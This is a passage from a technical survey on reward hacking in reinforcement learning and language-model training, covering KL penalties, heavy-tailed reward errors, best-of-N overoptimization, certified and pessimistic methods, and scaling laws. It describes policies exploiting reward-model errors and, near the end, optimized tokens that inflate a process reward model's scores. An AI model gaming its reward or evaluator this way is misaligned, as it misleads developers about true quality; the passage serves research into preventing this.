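Korkmaz (2021), in *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function for Non-Optimal Actions*, found that ordinary training estimated the values of inferior actions better than adversarial training did. In *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz later tested RADIAL by making agents take their second-ranked action. In the Atari game RoadRunner, this did little harm to an ordinary agent but greatly reduced the performance of the RADIAL agent, whose second choices were evidently much worse than its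 first. The RADIAL agent was also worse at identifying the most harmful action, and it overestimated the value of its best action.

A proof in the supplement shows how the penalty can cause such errors in SA-MDP, a related training method that rewards the network for a large gap between the values of the best and next-best actions. The network can widen this gap by inflating the best action's value. The table gives an example that meets the proof's conditions for observations that can change by up to 0.1.

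| Action | True value | Value with lower training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Second | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The false values increase the ordinary Bellman error by at most 0.04 but reduce the robustness penalty by about 0.23. They therefore have a lower total training loss than the true values, even though they overrate the best action and put the other two in the wrong order. The best action still comes first, so an agent that picks the highest estimate would behave correctly. An actor that follows the critic's gradient is more vulnerable to these errors, because it depends on the estimates for inferior actions on its way to the best one. The proof shows that false values can have the lower loss in one constructed task, and the RADIAL experiments covered only two games.

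Robust training also lowers returns. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary training with training against the strongest attacker they could find. The table gives average returns without an attack and under the most damaging of six attacks.

| Robot | Ordinary, no attack | Robust, no attack | Ordinary, worst attack | Robust, worst attack |
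|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

Robust training made the policies much harder to attack but cut their normal returns by 32% to 72%. In theory this loss is unnecessary if the attacker's changes are too small to alter which action is best, because the same policy is then optimal with and without an attack. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to training against the strongest attacker, which makes many mediocre policies impossible to improve with small updates. Their method, BARPO, adjusts the attacker's strength during training and consistently did better than standard robust training.

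Korkmaz, by contrast, describes the loss of accuracy as intrinsic to robust training. The two views are compatible because Li and colleagues' theory concerns the best policy, while Korkmaz's results concern the estimates for other actions. A developer who trains a critic this way to stop an actor from exploiting it may incur these drawbacks for protection against a different threat.

### Perturbing the reward model

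Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the idea of a certified radius to the reward model's weights instead of its input. They ask how much the weights would have to change to reverse the model's evaluation of a response. This is closer to the problem of exploitation because it treats the reward model as possibly wrong.

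SignCert-PO modifies the training algorithm Dr.GRPO. For each prompt, the language model writes K responses, and each response's advantage A is its reward model score minus the group's average score. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If an error in the reward model flips the sign from negative to positive, training makes a worse-than-average response more likely.

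The last layer of a typical reward model, called the head, computes the score as w · h + b, where h is the list of features that the earlier layers produce for a response. Write h̄ for the average of h over the group. The radius follows in three steps:

1. The constant b cancels, so A = w · (h − h̄).
2. Changing the head from w to w + δ changes the advantage by δ · (h − h̄). This is at most ‖δ‖ · ‖h − h̄‖, and it reaches that size if δ points along h − h̄ or directly against it.
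3. The smallest change that can bring the advantage to zero therefore has length

radius = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

An error of up to ε in the head can move the advantage towards zero, or past it, by as much as ε‖h − h̄‖. The worst-case advantage is then A × (1 − ε/radius), and SignCert-PO trains on this value instead of A. The table shows the calculation for an invented group of three responses, with ε = 0.5.

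| Response | Advantage A | ‖h − h̄‖ | Radius | Weight 1 − ε/radius | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | 5.0 | 0.80 | 0.38 | +1.5 |
| 2 | +5 | 13.0 | 0.38 | −0.30 | −1.5 |
| 3 | −9 | 12.7 | 0.71 | 0.29 | −2.6 |

Response 2 has the highest score, but its features are far from the group's average, so a small change to the head could reverse its advantage. Its weight is negative, so training makes the response less likely.

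In practice, Ono and colleagues set ε so that a fixed share of the radii in each batch, between 10% and 50%, falls below it, rather than estimating how wrong the head could be. Training therefore reverses the same share of advantages however good the reward model is. The radius is exact for changes to the head, but because ε is chosen this way, the method only ranks responses by reliability and doesn't guarantee that the remaining signs are right.

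The formula can also give a large radius to a response that the reward model overrates. Since A = w · (h − h̄), the radius equals the length of w times the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between w and h − h̄. It is largest for responses that differ from their group in the direction that the head rewards. If most of the head's weight is on a feature that detects lists, a list among similar prose answers gets nearly the largest radius possible. SignCert-PO then treats the list's score as reliable, even if the reward model greatly overrates lists.

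### Results against other methods

Ono and colleagues tested SignCert-PO on summaries of Reddit posts and on general instructions from the AlpacaFarm benchmark. A stronger model supplied the preferences for training the reward model and later judged the results. The comparison included three other protections:

- UWO, the ensemble method from Coste and colleagues that subtracts a penalty for disagreement, here with three reward models
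- BSPO, which keeps the policy close to behaviour that the data supports
- AdvPO, which estimates a single reward model's uncertainty from its training data

The table shows how often the trained model's responses beat reference responses, in percent.

| Task and model | Before training | Dr.GRPO | UWO | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
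| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings and took about as long per step as Dr.GRPO. In the sixth, it scored 12 points below BSPO and did no better than training without protection. The ensemble's members were smaller than the other methods' single reward model, to keep the total size similar, but using three full-sized ones on Pythia 1B didn't help (5.9%). A separate judge, from a model family not otherwise used in the experiment, ranked the methods on Pythia 1B in the same order.

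Much of SignCert-PO's advantage over Dr.GRPO on Pythia 1B comes from avoiding a late collapse. Dr.GRPO peaked at 55.8% during training and then fell to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%. A developer who knew when to stop Dr.GRPO could get most of the benefit without the new method, but knowing when to stop requires a measure of true quality. The researchers also used the stronger judge to choose every method's settings, so all the results in the table depend on some access to true quality.

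SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. When the penalty was very weak (β = 0.001), true quality collapsed under both SignCert-PO and Dr.GRPO. A version that weighted responses only by the size of their advantage scored 54.3% on Pythia 1B, so most of the improvement came from reducing the influence of responses close to the group's average. Unusual features, like those of response 2 in the example, mattered less.

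SignCert-PO helped most when the reward model had little training data. With 116,000 preference pairs, it raised the result on Pythia 1B from 21.0% to 60.0%. With 2.3 million pairs, which caused the reward model to overfit, Dr.GRPO scored 64.1% and every tested setting of SignCert-PO scored lower, from 43.0% to 56.1%.

### The rest of the reward model

Perturbing only the head leaves the features h unchanged. If the earlier layers map a correct proof and a subtly wrong one to the same features, the head gives both the same score whatever its weights w, so the radius can't reflect the mistake.

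A radius for all the weights would replace ‖h − h̄‖ with the length of the advantage's gradient with respect to every weight in the reward model. The square of this length is ‖h − h̄‖² plus a term for the earlier layers, so the head's radius is at least as large as the full radius and usually larger. For response 1 in the example, ‖h − h̄‖ is 5. If the gradient for the earlier layers has length 12, the full gradient has length 13 and the radius falls from 0.80 to 0.31.

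Ono and colleagues tested whether the head's radius at least ranks responses correctly. They added random noise to all the weights of a reward model and recorded how often each advantage kept its sign. This frequency had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the head's radius. The sign also matched the stronger judge's more often for responses with a larger radius. However, random noise is a weaker test than a deliberately chosen change, and individual responses could still have a large radius and the wrong sign despite the correlation.

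In 2026, computation and data still limit certification for language models. In the SignCert-PO experiments, computing the full gradient separately for each response ran out of memory even with relatively small reward models. The largest policy had 6.9 billion parameters, but its reward model had only 1 billion, and SignCert-PO raised that policy's win rate from 87.3% to 89.0% in a single run. The certificate that Afrin and Shihab computed for panels of judges needs far more checked answers than they had. Ono and colleagues list finding a radius for the whole reward model that is practical to compute as an open problem. Their current formula for that radius is also only an approximation. It assumes that the advantage changes in proportion to the weights, so it would not prove that the advantage keeps its sign under larger changes.

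## Restricting how far the policy can search

Ensembles, smoothing and certificates are mostly meant to make an evaluator's scores more trustworthy. A developer can instead leave the evaluator unchanged and keep the policy close to the logged data, or to a reference policy, where the scores tend to be more accurate. This works only if the restriction makes badly overrated options hard for the policy to reach. A KL penalty, the usual choice for language models, can fail to do this when those options are rare and the errors are very large.

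### Staying near the logged actions

One simple restriction in offline reinforcement learning subtracts a penalty from the critic's estimate, in proportion to the average squared distance between the actor's action and the logged ones. The average torque in the arm's log of 1,000 trials is −0.23, so apart from a constant the actor maximizes

Q̂(a) − k(a + 0.23)²

where k sets the strength of the penalty. If k is below about 0.40, the actor chooses +2, which has only 10 trials and which the critic overrates by 3.2. Between about 0.41 and 1.16 it chooses +1, the best torque. Above that it chooses 0, with a regret of 2.0, because 0 is closer to the average. The log doesn't reveal the right range for k, which depends on how wrong the critic is.

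A support constraint rules out actions with too little data and treats the rest equally. Requiring at least 100 trials excludes only +2, so the arm chooses +1 even though 0 is more common in the log. Continuous torques rarely repeat exactly, so the program can't count trials for each one. It needs a generative model of the logged actions, like the flow policy Zhou and colleagues used, and picks among that model's samples.

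Staying near the data also protects the critic's training targets. In the earlier example, the critic's estimates grew without limit, but they would have shrunk to their correct value of zero if the actor had kept to the logged torque. Hussing and colleagues' experiments showed that this protection is only partial with real networks.

### The KL penalty

For language models, the usual restriction is the KL penalty. The best policy under it, as before, is π⋆(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)/Z, where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for r and substitute the result into the objective, the expected score minus β times the KL divergence. The objective becomes

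β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π⋆.

The KL penalty for favouring a response grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. A policy that always gives a response with reference probability p has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) from the reference, which is 9.2 for a response that the reference gives once in 10,000 times. Suppose the reward model scores that response 10 points above all the others, which score equally. The best policy gives it 1.5% of the time when the penalty's weight, β, is 2 and 69% of the time when β is 1, even if the reward model has overrated it.

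### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when a KL penalty keeps reward model errors under control. It writes the score as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. Whether the penalty works depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct), and light-tailed otherwise.

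If the score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof constructs it by making responses that score above a threshold t more common, until they make up a share c/t of the total. Each scores more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is roughly

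(c/t) · ln[(c/t)/P(U > t)]

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. The table shows this for c = 10. The chance of a score above t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
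| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

The average score rises by at least about 10 points in every row. A policy in the last heavy-tailed row gives ordinary responses 99.9% of the time and gets its gain from the other 0.1%, which have enormous scores.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if true utility, V, is light-tailed, its average can't rise noticeably while the KL divergence is near zero. If only the error is heavy-tailed, the score can therefore grow without limit while true utility ends up no higher than the reference policy's. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

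Light-tailed errors allow a much better outcome. If X and V are both light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, the true utility of the best policy under the KL penalty grows without limit as β approaches zero. This result can fail without independence. Suppose V has a standard normal distribution, and X is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 but zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors. As the threshold for keeping a response rises, the average utility of the responses kept therefore falls back toward zero.

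The heavy-tail theorem shows that harmful policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the KL divergence are more likely to rise together under an ordinary penalty, which might let true utility rise too. They worry more about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value. Once the score is high, the policy can raise it further by making its rare exploits more extreme, while keeping its other responses good adds little to the score.

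A bounded reward prevents the problem, but clipping rewards can introduce another error. For example, a trading program with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Measuring the tails

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The Pythia scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the Llama responses, but Starling's scores for the random sequences were ambiguous.

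Random samples rarely include extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, but the Llama model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Using it 1% of the time would give a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama and raise the average score by only about 0.02. With the same divergence, a policy could write only the top-scoring one in 630,000 of Llama's own responses, which would raise the average far more.

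These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed but don't prove it, since the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A light tail alone also doesn't make a KL penalty safe. Earlier experiments had found that true quality falls under strong optimization even with reward models like these, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this is because error and utility aren't independent.

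In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a policy to exploit a reward model under a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail. Measurements made before training may therefore miss this heavier tail.

They propose replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order α > 1:

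(1/(α − 1)) · ln E[(π/π₀)^α], averaged over the reference policy's responses

Raising the ratio to a power heavily penalises a policy for strongly favouring rare responses. In the heavy-tailed example above, the divergence of order 2 rises from 9.2 to 13.8 as t goes from 100 to 10,000, while the KL divergence falls towards zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that bounding the Rényi divergence also bounds the average score when the tails fall at least as fast as e^(−t^θ), for any θ > 0. This doesn't show that true quality improves.

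One experiment made a small reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to 10, which left the ranking of responses unchanged. Under the KL penalty, quality as judged by a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, while under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 it usually rose and levelled off. All runs used β = 1, and the Rényi divergence at these orders is never smaller than the KL divergence, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty.

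### Why best-of-N fails for large N

Best-of-N sampling has no explicit penalty, but a small N keeps the search close to the reference policy. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) worked out how large N can get before this protection fails. They measure the reward model's quality by ε, its root-mean-square error on responses from the reference policy.

Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses to a prompt are good, with a true reward of 0.9, and nearly all the others have a true reward of 0.5. The reward model scores these correctly. One response in 10,000 is worthless but gets a score of 1, so ε is only 0.01.

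| N | Chance of choosing a worthless response | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.504 | 0.504 |
| 16 | 0.16% | 0.560 | 0.559 |
| 256 | 2.5% | 0.873 | 0.848 |
| 4,096 | 34% | 0.934 | 0.598 |
| 65,536 | 99.9% | 1.000 | 0.001 |

The policy has to draw enough samples to find a good response but too few to find a worthless one. Here the best number of samples, N, is about 375, which gives an average true reward of 0.858.

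A short calculation gives the general pattern. Define the coverage number of a policy π as

C(π) = the average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over π's own responses

The coverage number C(π) is 1 for the reference policy and grows as π concentrates on responses that the reference rarely gives. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error on π's responses is at most ε√C(π). Best-of-N can't make any response more than N times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so its coverage number is at most N and its average overstatement is at most ε√N. At N = 4,096 in the table, this limit is 0.64 and the actual overstatement is 0.34.

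Huang and colleagues prove that the regret of best-of-N relative to a good policy π⋆ is at most, up to constants and logarithms,

R · C(π⋆)/N + ε√N

where R is the highest possible reward. The first term falls as N grows, because the sample is more likely to include a response as good as π⋆'s. The second rises because of the reward model's errors. With the best N, the bound shrinks only as ε^(2/3), and they construct problems where no choice of N does better. At ε = 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times as large as ε.

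Best-of-N matches the best possible rate under a stricter condition called uniform coverage, which limits the largest ratio π⋆/π₀ instead of the average one. Suppose most of π⋆'s responses are twice as likely under π⋆ as under the reference policy π₀, but 1% are 1,000 times as likely. The average ratio is then about 12, far below the largest. Best-of-N needs a number of samples proportional to the largest ratio to imitate π⋆ reliably, and drawing that many exposes it to more of the reward model's errors.

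### InferenceTimePessimism

The limit on the average error also gives a lower bound of the kind that is safe to maximize. For every policy π,

average true reward ≥ average score − ε√C(π) ≥ average score − βC(π)/2 − ε²/(2β)

for any β > 0. The last term doesn't depend on π, so maximizing this bound means maximizing the score minus a penalty on C(π), known as a χ² penalty. By the lower-bound argument, the resulting policy's regret relative to π⋆ is at most ε√C(π⋆) + βC(π⋆)/2 + ε²/(2β). With the best β, this equals 2ε√C(π⋆).

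Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, approximates this policy without retraining the language model:

1. It draws N responses from the reference policy and scores them.
2. It finds a cutoff λ for which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over the sample is 1.
3. It gives each response the weight max(0, (score − λ)/β), which is how many times more likely than under the reference the response should become.
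4. It goes through the responses in random order, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

In the invented example with β = 0.001, the cutoff is about 0.80. Ordinary responses get no weight, good ones make up 98% of the output, and worthless ones make up 2%. The average true reward is 0.882, compared with 0.858 for the best N and about 0.83 for the best KL-penalized policy. Worthless responses score 1, only 0.1 higher than good ones, so linear weights give them an advantage of about 2 to 1. The KL penalty's exponential weights magnify such differences much more.

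Drawing more samples brings the output closer to this fixed policy, whereas in best-of-N it changes the policy itself. For any fixed β, the guarantee therefore holds for every sufficiently large N. Huang and colleagues call the algorithm "scaling-monotonic", but its performance can still fall toward the guaranteed level as N grows, though not below it.

The guarantee may be weak if β is badly chosen. In the example, β = 0.1 restricts the policy so much that the average true reward is only 0.52, while at β = 0.00001 the policy selects only worthless responses. The best β depends on ε and C(π⋆), which a developer usually doesn't know.

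Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm with four reward models on mathematics and science questions. Each cell in the table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer from the language model Phi-3-Mini, first for best-of-N with N = 8,192 and then for InferenceTimePessimism.

| Questions | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | Armo-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −5.6 / +0.9 | +4.1 / +5.6 | +12.1 / +12.0 | +13.1 / +12.4 |
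| MMLU | −5.6 / −0.7 | +7.6 / +14.3 | +25.4 / +24.5 | +16.2 / +21.1 |
| MATH | +3.3 / +3.4 | +15.4 / +18.4 | +41.7 / +41.5 | +21.7 / +26.7 |

InferenceTimePessimism had its clearest advantage on GSM8K with OASST, the smallest reward model, where best-of-N did worse than no selection. Many of the other differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because the researchers tuned β but not N. They point out that these tasks suit best-of-N, since answers are either right or wrong. The ideal policy then makes every correct answer more likely by the same factor, so the average and largest ratios are equal.

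### Adapting the caution to each prompt

A fixed level of caution can also waste good responses. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust it for each prompt. Their method gives a response with score r, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the weight

[1 + (α − 1)r/λ]^(1/(α − 1))

where λ is now a fixed setting that controls how strongly the scores count. As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weight of the KL penalty, and at α = 2 it is linear in the score. With λ = 0.1, a response scoring 1.0 gets 148 times the weight of one scoring 0.5 when α is close to 1, 2.9 times at α = 1.5 and 1.8 times at α = 2.

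The method sets α from the highest scores in the sample. It uses the Hill estimator, a standard statistic for tails, to calculate κ, which is large when many responses score close to the maximum. It then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is typically the median κ over all prompts. Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a "heavy tail", but their rewards are bounded, so this differs from Kwa and colleagues' definition. Hsu and colleagues argue that caution is better when high scores are common, because favoring the very highest scores then adds little real quality and more error. When high scores are rare, a cautious rule would seldom pick the few excellent responses.

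Hsu and colleagues tested samples of up to 1,024 responses on the same three sets of questions and on general instructions. Best-of-N eventually lost accuracy in many settings as its scores kept rising, and InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally reached a higher peak than InferenceTimePessimism, without Best-of-N's later decline. Part of this gap may come from how Hsu and colleagues define the pessimistic rule, with weights proportional to the score and without the cutoff that Huang and colleagues subtract. If the experiments used that version, a response scoring 1.0 could get at most twice the weight of one scoring 0.5.

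The Hill estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 samples, and scores that form several clusters can distort it. It also describes the scores, not their errors, so κ is the same whether many near-perfect scores mean that the prompt is easy or that the reward model overrates a common style.

### Optimizing against the worst plausible reward

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) measure the evaluator's quality differently. They assume that its score, the proxy, has a known correlation ρ with the true reward on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Their policy maximizes its return under the worst reward function with this correlation.

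Rescale the proxy P and the true reward so that both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The true reward then equals ρP + √(1 − ρ²) · Z, where Z is an unknown part that is uncorrelated with P. In the worst case, Z is lowest exactly where the new policy goes more often than the reference. This gives

worst-case return = ρp − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − p²)

where p is the policy's average proxy reward, and χ² is its coverage number minus 1, calculated from visits to states and actions. Suppose ρ = 0.6 and p = 2. A policy with χ² = 5 has a worst case of 1.2 − 0.8 = +0.4, so it must beat the reference. One with χ² = 13 reaches the same proxy reward by moving further away, and its worst case is 1.2 − 2.4 = −1.2.

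The bound holds only if the new policy stays within the states and actions that the reference visits. Elsewhere, the assumed correlation places no limit on how low the reward can be. In practice, a second network estimates how much more often the new policy visits each state and action than the reference does, and it may miss rare ones.

Liu and colleagues compared their max-min method with ORPO, an earlier method by Laidlaw and colleagues that subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy return. The table gives average true rewards in five tasks. The first four are simulations, and the last trains a language model on a small reward model and scores it with a larger one.

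| Task | Reference policy | ORPO | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic response | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Tomato watering | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

The max-min policy beat the reference in all five tasks, while ORPO did worse than the reference in pandemic response. ORPO had a higher true reward than the max-min policy in three tasks, but its setting was chosen using the true reward, which a developer normally can't see.

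The max-min method mainly improved the worst case. On rewards rescaled so that the reference scores 0, its worst case for the language model was −0.10, compared with −1.84 for ORPO, but its actual improvement was smaller, at 5.38 against 8.30. The worst case was below zero in all five tasks, so the bound never guaranteed the improvements that the policies achieved.

The results also depend heavily on ρ. In the tomato task, training with ρ = 0.4 gave a true reward of 8.24, but training with ρ = 0.7 gave 0.16, far below the reference. Liu and colleagues chose ρ by comparing worst-case returns. Estimating ρ directly would require true rewards for at least some states and actions.

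### Good options outside the trusted region

All these restrictions make unusual options harder to choose, including the good ones. Huang and colleagues prove that no method that relies on the reward model's scores can avoid this drawback. For every such method, there is a problem where the method's regret relative to some policy with coverage number at most C is at least ε√C/4, provided C is at least 16.

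The reason is again that the average error can be small even when the error on a rare response is large. The error on a response with reference probability p can be as large as ε/√p without being noticed. With ε = 0.01 and p = 1/10,000, that is an error of 1, the whole range of the reward.

The worthless response in the best-of-N example had exactly this probability and error. If it had deserved its score of 1, best-of-N with 65,536 samples would have earned almost 1.00 instead of 0.001. InferenceTimePessimism would still have chosen the response just 2% of the time and earned 0.90. As with errors that a whole ensemble shares, the scores alone aren't enough to determine which strategy is right.

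## Reward models under optimization, and retraining them on their failures

A reward model's scores can't show whether a rare response deserves its high rating, so a developer needs more labels to find out. An obvious plan is to search for responses that the reward model overrates, judge them some other way, and retrain the model on those judgments. This works well against failures already found. It is much less clear that searching will ever stop turning up new ones. Some of the best evidence comes from programs that play Go.

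### Gold models and overoptimization curves

Human judgments cost too much to collect at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those pairs. They then optimized a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

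The proxy score kept climbing, but the gold score rose and then fell. Two simple formulas described the gold score well:

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants that differ between proxies. A larger α makes the initial gain faster, and a larger β makes the decline start earlier. For best-of-N, the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N reward formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

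The table uses invented constants, with α = 1 and two values of β.

| N | KL divergence | Gold score, β = 0.25 | Gold score, β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 | 1.54 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 | 1.66 |

With β = 0.25, the gold score peaks near N = 150, where d = α/(2β) = 2, and has lost a third of its peak gain by N = 60,000. With β = 0.15, the score is still rising at N = 60,000.

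Larger proxies reached higher peak gold scores. Each tenfold increase in parameters changed the constants by roughly the same amount. Under reinforcement learning, α hardly varied with size, and the benefit came from a lower β. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons had no effect on it.

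Policy size had little effect on how quickly a policy exploited the proxy. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The method of optimization mattered more. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-N did for a similar gain, so equal KL divergences don't mean equal amounts of optimization. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

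Selection of random error can't explain the decline by itself. If true quality and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed with equal variances, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true quality on average, however high the score already is. Quality would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must either have a different distribution or arise in some other way, for instance because the proxy fails on unusual responses.

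### The amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more data. One came four years later, from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence.

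The theory treats the task as picking from a long list of possible responses. Each response's true reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses suit any given prompt.

- A policy with a KL divergence of at most K can gain at most σ√(2K) over the reference policy.
- M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about the others, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The best of the 2pM responses beats the average by at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

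The second limit comes from the same inequality that bounded an ensemble's largest error, applied to true rewards. Whichever limit is lower applies. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset that comes within a constant factor of that limit by comparing every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses.

The data limit rises very slowly with the number of comparisons because it depends on their logarithm. With σ = 1 and p = 1, the limit is 3.77 for 600 comparisons and 5.16 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%. Doubling the limit reached with 1,000 comparisons would take about 8 trillion. The formula also suggests that K, which sets how far the policy can move, should grow in step with ln(pM), because a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

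In the theory, optimization past this point is useless but harmless, because the reward model gives every response its posterior mean reward, which is right on average for whatever the optimizer selects. A trained reward model has no such guarantee, so further optimization can lower the gold score.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. When they flipped a third of the labels to imitate noise, ln M fit slightly better than √ln M. The experiments therefore rule out fast growth more firmly than they establish the square root,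 although √ln M was significantly better than every alternative for the two larger proxies with clean labels.

### Three levels of pressure on process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a worked solution, whereas the reward models above score only the complete response. Developers hoped that this closer supervision would reward sound reasoning. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two Skywork models (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and a Qwen model (7 billion), all for mathematics. The Skywork models estimate the chance of eventual success, so a solution's score is the score of its last step. The Qwen model locates the first error, so a solution's score is the lowest of its step scores.

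The researchers also edited existing solutions, without optimizing the edits, and measured how the scores from the two 7-billion-parameter models changed. Rephrasing a solution or making it wordier usually changed its score by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, as it should. Changing the numbers in the question, so that the solution no longer matched it, lowered the average score by 0.85 with Qwen and 0.45 with Skywork. Inserting a false assumption lowered it by 0.78 with Qwen and 0.15 with Skywork. The paper is inconsistent about solutions paired with an unrelated question. Its discussion says Skywork catches them, but its averages show a larger drop for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20).

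Next, the researchers used each model's gradient to find 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. They optimized the tokens on eight solutions and tested them on eight others.

| Model | Flawed solutions | With the added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The tokens that inflated the small Skywork model's scores were mostly formatting tokens and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The larger Skywork model was fairly robust, and the search failed completely against Qwen, possibly because a high score for one step can't make up for a low score elsewhere.

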